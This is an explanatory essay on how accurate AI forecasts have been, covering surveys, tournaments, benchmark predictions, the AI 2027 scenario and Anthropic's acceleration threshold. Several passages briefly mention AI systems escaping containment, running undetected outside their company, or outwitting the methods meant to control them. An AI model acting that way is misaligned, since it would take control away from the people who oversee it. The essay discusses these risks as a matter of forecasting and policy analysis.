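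Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Most therefore expected such machines by about 2022, which was too early, but by much less than Simon's date. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed the most extreme forecast of the period to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, quoting him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser also suggests that sceptics had less reason to publish their views, so the surviving forecasts may make the field look more confident than it was.

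### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. About 36% put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but too distant for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their predicted waiting times were spread much like those of the rest.

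The two researchers also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they used recorded how each person made a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, and Good and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions.

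AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of all six doing so would have been 1.6% (0.5^6). People who volunteered a date in public also tended to predict AI about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. The same bias probably affects the individual forecasts that newspapers quote today.

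Recent forecasts do not fit the old pattern, in which AI seemed always to be twenty years away and the expected date moved a year later every year. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI was about fifty years away in 2020 and only four years away in July 2026, so the expected date moved about forty years earlier. The newer forecast could still be wrong.

### Cars, scans and quantum computers

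In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the end of 2024 driverless cars provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. By then Waymo's cars could carry passengers without a driver, but the company had to expand city by city.

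The superforecaster Dan Mayland expects the driverless share to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thinks the experts paid too little attention to regulation and physical obstacles. If he is right, they overestimated how fast driverless cars would spread, as Musk did, but by less.

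Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong, and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, so a forecast of how well AI would read them was a poor guide to whether hospitals would still need radiologists.

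Quantum computing companies have missed dates too. In 2007 the Canadian company D-Wave planned to have a machine with 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008, but it did not sell one with more than 1,000 until 2015, and those qubits could not run Shor's algorithm. In 2019 Google's researchers greatly underestimated ordinary computers. They said a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a calculation that their quantum chip had done in 200 seconds. IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough, and in 2021 a Chinese team found a way to do it in about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips.

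Errors about quantum computers have also gone the other way, since estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen. Hardware has arrived late, but the task has also become smaller, so there is no simple way to correct forecasts of Q-day using past errors.

### The tournament of 2022

The best test of recent forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its four stages. The 169 superforecasters and experts forecast alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

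By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
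| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss, although the mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would learn to reason would probably have been wrong about all four.

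The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. This is partly because the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

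The scoring of rare events also helps to explain the tie. One common measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. Lower is better, so the experts did clearly better. If the event had not happened, the superforecasters would have done better, but only by about 0.007. They could therefore make up for the Olympiad question on about 17 other events that never happened, if both groups gave the same forecasts. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

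Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to start from trends when forecasting a few years ahead, but a weaker reason to rely on them when asking about a sudden break, because a rule that assumes no breaks will look good in any period without one.

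### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2025 LEAP asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, about 20% by 2030 and 10% by 2027. AI solved such a problem in September 2026.

These forecasts were not quite as bad as they look, because the question required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. It took seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. Even a forecaster who knew in 2025 what would happen in September 2026 should have given official recognition by 2027 almost no chance. Mayland noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the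 panel's median, largely because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Hassabis was about right on the date, although OpenAI found a solution first.

The rules do not explain every forecasting error. According to Benjamin Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast in December 2024 when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind, and their median was about 2054. That was 28 years too late. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, but that question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

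Todd had expected a longer gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that require new ideas. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI matched the best school students in mid-2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months later.

Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment or AI solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people respond by choosing a new milestone. He is right that a warning sign is useless if nobody changes their mind when it appears, but people can also choose the wrong sign. Some early researchers thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only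 play chess. The systems that solve mathematical problems today can do far more, so they are much stronger evidence of general ability, even though mathematics suits AI unusually well.

### Forecasts for a single year

People who followed AI closely did much better over one year. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and posts on X, forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

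| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
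| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group overestimated one benchmark score and was almost exactly right about two others, so benchmark forecasts have not always predicted progress that was too slow. The group's largest errors were about money and public opinion.

LEAP's broader panel did worse on FrontierMath. In 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He later realised that scores do not rise in a straight line. While a test is still very hard, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds of success instead of the score:

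Odds = score ÷ (1 − score)

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% during 2025. If the odds of a correct answer had kept multiplying at the same rate, the score would have been about 90% by September 2026, close to the true figure. A straight-line projection gives 70%. But the right curve is much easier to find in hindsight, and the odds method is sensitive to its starting point. Just before 2025 began, OpenAI announced a model that scored 24%, and starting from that score gives only 55%.

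LEAP's forecast of AI's time horizon had a similar fault. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected the horizon to rise from an hour and a half to 3.4 hours by December 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured between 2019 and early 2025. Some forecasters had already adopted a four-month doubling time, which would have given more than six hours. A model came close to 3.4 hours within weeks, so the experts seem to have extrapolated an outdated trend.

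### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contains enough dated detail to be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of progress on each measure with the pace in their own scenario. In February they estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

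In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. If the rest of the scenario unfolds at the same relative speed, it was too fast by a year or two at most, though many readers considered it absurdly fast.

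That last condition matters because the figure combines very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. Progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. Giving equal weight to every prediction instead of every category would have raised February's figure from about 65% to 75%.

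Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, although they published the individual grades. They also found that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario required. In November they moved their dates earlier, partly because METR's autumn report on Anthropic had reversed that finding. The scenario's hardest predictions, about superintelligence and who controls it, are still untested.

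### Capabilities and their effects

Todd scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen months.

Revenue also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's revenue would be $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

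Forecasts for the whole economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American output, an industry of that size can grow far faster than anyone expected and still not show up clearly in national statistics. So moving a forecast of AI's abilities earlier is not by itself a reason to move a forecast of mass unemployment or explosive growth by the same amount. Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he treated a forecast of AI's abilities as a forecast of its effect on employment.

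Todd's scoring has its own limits, because he chose the forecasts and covered a period in which progress sped up. Nearly any forecast based on older trends would have been too slow in that period. If he had scored 18 months that began in 1970, he would have found the opposite. The yearly State of AI Report has a longer record, with 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. Its authors count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. How good it is to be right 48% of the time depends on how bold the forecasts were.

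### From a few years to several decades

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared how each group judged the risks to humanity by 2100. They found almost no connection between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were.

In a survey by Epoch AI, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on every test score for the next year and still disagree about whether those scores show that AI is closer to running a company or a country. Short-term results have therefore hardly tested this disagreement, which is the one that matters most for a point of no return.

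The next large set of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99% ÷ 91%), which is almost no evidence. Either way, the question is about the arrival of a technology, and forecasters will still have no scored record on whether people can reverse its effects.

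## Why are sudden, irreversible changes so hard to forecast?

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. Forecasters of a point of no return get no such feedback, because the event would happen at most once and might leave nobody to check the forecast. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting with planning for pandemics, where the stakes are high but the events are too rare for modellers to learn much from them. Researchers have proposed partial remedies for most of the difficulties.

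### Forecasts that cannot pay out

A forecaster who privately puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% has a reason to report 0%. Forecasters can be rewarded only if humanity survives, and in that case a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is worse than the score of 0 for a 0% forecast. Prediction markets have the same problem. A contract that pays out only if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, so its price would stay near zero however great the danger was.

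Events that people would survive can still be too distant for a prediction market. At 4% interest, 5.5 cents put in a bank today will grow to a dollar by 2100, so even a trader who was certain of an event would pay no more than 5.5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in that year. The market could pay interest on the money, but few people want to wait 74 years for a result. Sarma and colleagues add that a rich participant can easily distort prices in a market with few traders.

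One remedy is to ask proxy questions, which can be answered sooner and should tell us something about the distant event. For example, a forecaster might see a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2050. She chooses a warning sign, such as an AI system running undetected outside its company for at least a month at some point before 2030. She gives this a 60% chance if people are going to lose control and a 20% chance if they are not. Her overall chance of the sign appearing is then 24% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%). If it appears, her forecast for 2050 should rise to 25%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to about 5%.

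In 2030 the organisers can score the 24%, but they still won't be able to score the 60% and the 20%, which connect the warning sign to the loss of control. Proxy questions are most useful when optimists and pessimists expect different answers. The early questions in the 2022 tournament did little to show which group was right.

### Using other people's opinions as the answer

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no answer to check them against. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question separately, and each person tries to predict the other group's median. If both groups expect each other to reason well, the best way to predict that median is to estimate the true probability. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers could be checked and found it about as accurate as ordinary scoring. The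 organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for extinction and other distant events.

Reciprocal scoring can't expose a mistake that both groups make. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but superforecasters in that tournament had given this only a 2.3% chance. A participant who thought the chance was 50% would have scored best under reciprocal scoring by answering about 2%.

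Another approach is to let a panel of experts decide later what happened. The expert panel LEAP used this method in its first survey, in 2025. It asked its members to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

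Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. One forecaster might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panellist chooses that scenario, and otherwise expect no one to choose it. Both would answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress almost no chance. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to describe the figure as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

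The critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents could not choose anything slower, which might have made fast progress seem normal. One of the organisers replied that a "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

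LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids confusing votes with probabilities. LEAP asks for the chance that *more than half* of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which either happens or doesn't. But a panel can settle a question only if its members are alive and free to say what they think, so the method is much better for forecasting AGI than extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

### How wording changes the answer

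In their surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would be 50% likely, and others for the probability that it would happen within a certain number of years. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates. One possible reason is that naming a year leads people to start by imagining that the event happens, while giving a probability leads them to also think about ways it might not.

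Such framing can move forecast dates by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the 13-year shift in the median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Comparing two surveys can therefore be very misleading unless both used the same wording.

The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others gave it as "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Both versions influence the answer, because people rarely think of percentages below 1%, and a list of very unlikely events suggests that extinction belongs among them.

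Earlier questions can also affect later answers. This may explain the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation. People asked about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had thought of a job that machines would take over last. They had just been picturing the hardest cases, while the other group had read only a short definition. The organisers had not expected such a large gap.

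How people define AGI affects what they recommend as well as when they expect it to arrive. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants responded to the imagined arrival of AGI. Their recommendations varied greatly depending on what they understood AGI to mean and how much time they thought they had.

The best remedy is to randomly assign forecasters different wordings of the question and publish the results for each wording separately, so that readers can see how much the answers depend on it. Organisers can also show people the contradictions in their own answers. Someone who names 2045 as the median date but gives only a 35% chance by 2045 can then decide which answer to keep. This makes forecasts more consistent, though they can still be wrong.

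### Which past events should count?

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict. An insurer estimating the risk that a house will burn down can look at thousands of similar houses. For a transformation of civilisation, people disagree about which cases are similar and even how to count them.

World economic growth has moved to a much faster mode once since farming began about 12,000 years ago. If such changes are equally likely in every year, the chance of another within ten years is about 0.08%. But a change might depend on how much the economy has grown rather than on time. By Roodman's figures, world output has doubled about 16 times since farming began. At today's growth rate, it would grow by a little less than half a doubling in ten years, so the same history gives a chance of about 2.7%, more than thirty times the first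 estimate.

For an event that has never happened, forecasters can use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is:

Chance = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Researchers have worked on AI under that name since 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 12% chance in the next ten. But if earlier computers were far too weak for the attempts to count, the starting year might be 2012, when neural networks began to take over the field, and the chance would be 40%.

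| Reference class | Event | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | A much faster growth mode | 0.08% |
| Doublings of the economy since then | The same | 2.7% |
| Years of AI research since 1956 | AGI | 12% |
| Years of AI research since 2012 | AGI | 40% |

Choosing a reference class is just as difficult for irreversible harm. The many earlier predictions of the end of the world are a poor guide to whether warnings about AI are right. All of them were wrong, but nobody would be left to record a correct one, so the record would look the same however dangerous the world was. Others compare AI with encounters between societies of very unequal power, which often ended badly for the weaker side, as in the Spanish invasion of Mexico. People who make this comparison assume that AI would act like a rival society, which is one of the main points in dispute.

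A forecaster can reduce the problem by using several reference classes and showing the result from each. If the results are similar, the choice of class hardly matters. If they range from 0.08% to 40%, the historical record doesn't narrow the answer much, and the forecast has to rely mainly on evidence about AI itself.

### Small differences in pace

Models based on such evidence are often extremely sensitive to their assumptions. One example is a model of an intelligence explosion in which each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

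| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 95% | 11.4 months | 32 months | 80 months |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 38 months | 33 years |
| 100% | 12 months | 40 months | Never ends |

If AI capability first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the doublings take 40 months in total. At 95%, they take 80 months. But after three doublings, which take nearly a year, the two cases are only about 17 days apart. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. Much of an explosion might therefore be over before measurements could distinguish it from steady progress.

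The forecast for a thousandfold improvement varies much less, from 26 to 40 months. Modellers can therefore forecast more reliably by predicting when ability will reach a definite level instead of when an equation becomes infinite. But the improvement that matters might be ten-thousandfold or a millionfold, and the forecasts for the different cases move further apart with every doubling.

Another weakness of models that compare computers with the brain is that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, as Sarma and colleagues note. If the computing power used to train AI grows fivefold each year, every extra factor of ten delays the forecast date by about 1.4 years, so a millionfold disagreement about the brain shifts the date by between eight and nine years. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the same disagreement shifts it by about twenty years.

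Sarma and colleagues found that each influential model was usually the work of one person or team, and that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results. They recommend paying independent groups to look for errors, vary the assumptions and compare old predictions with what happened, as climate scientists already do. This would catch mistakes such as the error in AI 2027's published graph sooner, but even good models will give uncertain forecasts if nobody knows whether each doubling takes 90% or 95% as long as the one before.

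### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

AI companies hold the data that would help forecasters most. Sarma and colleagues mention records of code changes, measures of researchers' productivity and data on how experiments move from idea to result. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these private, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic. An outsider who sees only finished products may not notice an acceleration until months after it began.

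When companies do publish figures, they often get them by asking staff. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was low and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers are hard to get. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's systems are much better, so the 19% is out of date, but the experiment still shows that people can misjudge the direction of an effect as well as its size.

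Test scores can mislead too. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a high score. This access gave outsiders a reason to doubt the score, though it does not prove that OpenAI used the answers.

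One proposal is for companies to agree on standard measures of how much of their research AI does, and to share the results with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators. Each company has a reason to wait for the others, because the figures might help its rivals or attract new rules. Sarma and colleagues therefore think governments or an industry agreement may have to arrange it. They also recommend that independent organisations keep some benchmark problems secret and continue to write new ones.

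### Who answers, and what they want

Low response rates can distort a survey even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 30% of AI researchers are worried about extinction, and 20% of the worried researchers reply to a survey about AI risk, compared with 10% of the others. The overall response rate would be 13%, close to that of the 2023 survey, but 46% of the replies would come from worried researchers.

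O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey on other grounds. They argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as though they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their own survey asked an open question about researchers' main worry, which avoids suggesting an answer. But only 7.6% of those invited replied, so it can't show what the other 92% think. A better approach would be to choose a few hundred researchers at random, pay them and keep asking until nearly all had replied.

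Some critics think commercial motives explain much of the alarm. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic predictions add to the hype about AI and help the industry raise money. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls human extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public.

A company might repeat such warnings for this reason, but they could still be true. The argument applies less well to employees who resign or call for a slowdown, since they may lose money if governments listen to them. Others have motives too. A charity that fights extinction can raise more money when extinction seems close, and a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits when the public is calm. Scoring people's past forecasts is a better test than guessing at their motives, and company leaders have recently scored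 better than most other groups.

Investment is a similar kind of evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests they believed their own forecasts. But the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions are not independent. A company might also invest because it fears falling behind, even if it doubts that AGI is near.

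Sarma and colleagues trust the general shift towards earlier dates much more than any particular date, because surveys, markets and models have all moved in the same direction. This is reasonable, but they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives. If many of them rely on the same few graphs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Forecasts that change what happens

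Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Predictions that AGI will arrive soon attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. Something similar happened with computer chips after Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chipmakers later used the trend to plan their research, and Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

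A warning can prevent the disaster it forecasts. Governments acted on scientists' warnings about the ozone layer, for instance, and prevented the worst of the damage. If scientists forecast a 40% chance of disaster and governments respond by cutting that chance to 5%, the disaster will probably not happen. People may then conclude that the scientists were wrong, even though their forecast prompted the response.

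Conditional forecasts can separate the two possibilities by giving one chance of disaster if governments act and another if they don't, but they are easy to misread. Governments are most likely to halt AI development after a frightening accident, so a forecaster might expect more disasters with a halt than without one, even if a halt reduces the danger. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than office workers, although hospitals help people. To measure the effect of a policy, organisers should ask forecasters to imagine that it starts on a given date for reasons unrelated to the danger.

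### Warning signs before a tipping point

A civilisation might not need to forecast the date of a point of no return if it could recognise that point shortly before reaching it. Some natural systems show warning signs. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, explains that a system nearing a tipping point often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down.

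A simple equation shows what an observer would see. Let the system's deviation from its normal state follow the rule:

Next deviation = φ × present deviation + random shock

The number φ is the fraction of a shock that remains after one time step. As the tipping point approaches, φ rises towards 1. Old shocks have then faded less when new ones arrive, so each measurement resembles the one before it more closely and the system swings more widely. The system's variance, a measure of how widely it swings, equals the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − φ²).

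| φ | Steps to recover halfway | Variance, compared with the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

Ecologists have used a whole lake in the United States to test whether warning signs appear before a sudden change. They gradually added large predatory fish until the food web changed, and reported in 2011 that the signs had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

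The method fails if one large shock pushes the system past the tipping point while φ is still low, or if conditions change so fast that the system passes that point before slower recovery becomes visible. It can also give false alarms, because larger shocks alone can make the swings grow. Above all, it requires many measurements of a system that was fairly stable to begin with.

AI fits these conditions badly. Its abilities are rising quickly instead of varying around a normal level, and an intelligence explosion would be the kind of fast change that leaves little time for warning signs. The nearest equivalent might be how quickly institutions recover from small failures. If companies took a day to regain control of an escaped AI system one year, a week the next and a month the year after, the trend would be worrying. But such incidents are few and differ widely, and companies may not report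 them all, so nobody could calculate a reliable φ.

### Is there a fire alarm?

Even clear evidence might not make people act, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room, who were secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

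Yudkowsky thought there would be no clear signal that AGI was near. He said experts can be wrong about a breakthrough shortly before they make it themselves. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Yudkowsky also expected people to keep finding reasons why each new result didn't show that AGI was near.

Events since then partly support him, because people have often responded to AI reaching a milestone by choosing a new one. But in his examples experts were too cautious, and he could have found just as many in which they were too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was. People also act without an alarm, as when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while scientists were still arguing about the details.

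In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, makes the stronger claim that the main disagreements about AI safety will not be settled until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone at about 50%, expects decisions in the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, and wants a pause now.

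Answers are likely to come late because developers can test their safety methods only on the systems they have. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving accepted that the companies' plans could work. But all the evidence for them comes from AI that is still worse than people in important ways, and methods that control such a system may fail on one that can outwit its makers. Developers couldn't fully test a method for controlling superintelligence until superintelligence existed.

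That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but some things can still be learned in time. Tests on today's systems can show that a safety method fails, even if they can't show that it will always work. Within weeks, METR's report also changed several forecasters' minds about the pace of AI research. An unsettled debate doesn't justify a figure of 50% either. If a disaster required three independent failures, each with an even chance, its probability would be 12.5%. If any one of them were enough, it would be 87.5%. Irving says he does not claim precision and uses the 50% figure to stress how much is unknown.

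### Anthropic's tripwire

A tripwire is a threshold, chosen in advance, that obliges somebody to act. Its purpose is to prevent people from explaining away each new result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research.
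- The likely cause is AI doing the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

The wording of this threshold was also ambiguous. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified it after readers noticed this. Cotra estimates that researchers must become about ten times as productive for overall progress to double, so the threshold would have been reached much earlier under the second reading.

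Anthropic and its reviewers then disagreed about when it had crossed the threshold. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two but, according to Brinsa, it added in the private version that a higher factor seemed plausible. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had crossed it.

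Four days later, the company told potential investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it told investors this, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the statement to investors concerns the company's future research and the earlier one concerns a single model. If the July models had met the threshold, the announcement came almost four months late.

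The announcement did not stop anything. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on a public list of safety improvements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an older, stricter version would have made the company stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. One executive said it made little sense to make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

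Anthropic's threshold has therefore been more useful for informing people than for slowing AI development. It gave outsiders a definition to check the company against, and reports such as AP (2026) brought METR's finding to a general audience the day it came out. In that respect the threshold resembled a fire alarm, but governments and rival companies had not agreed on how to respond to it.

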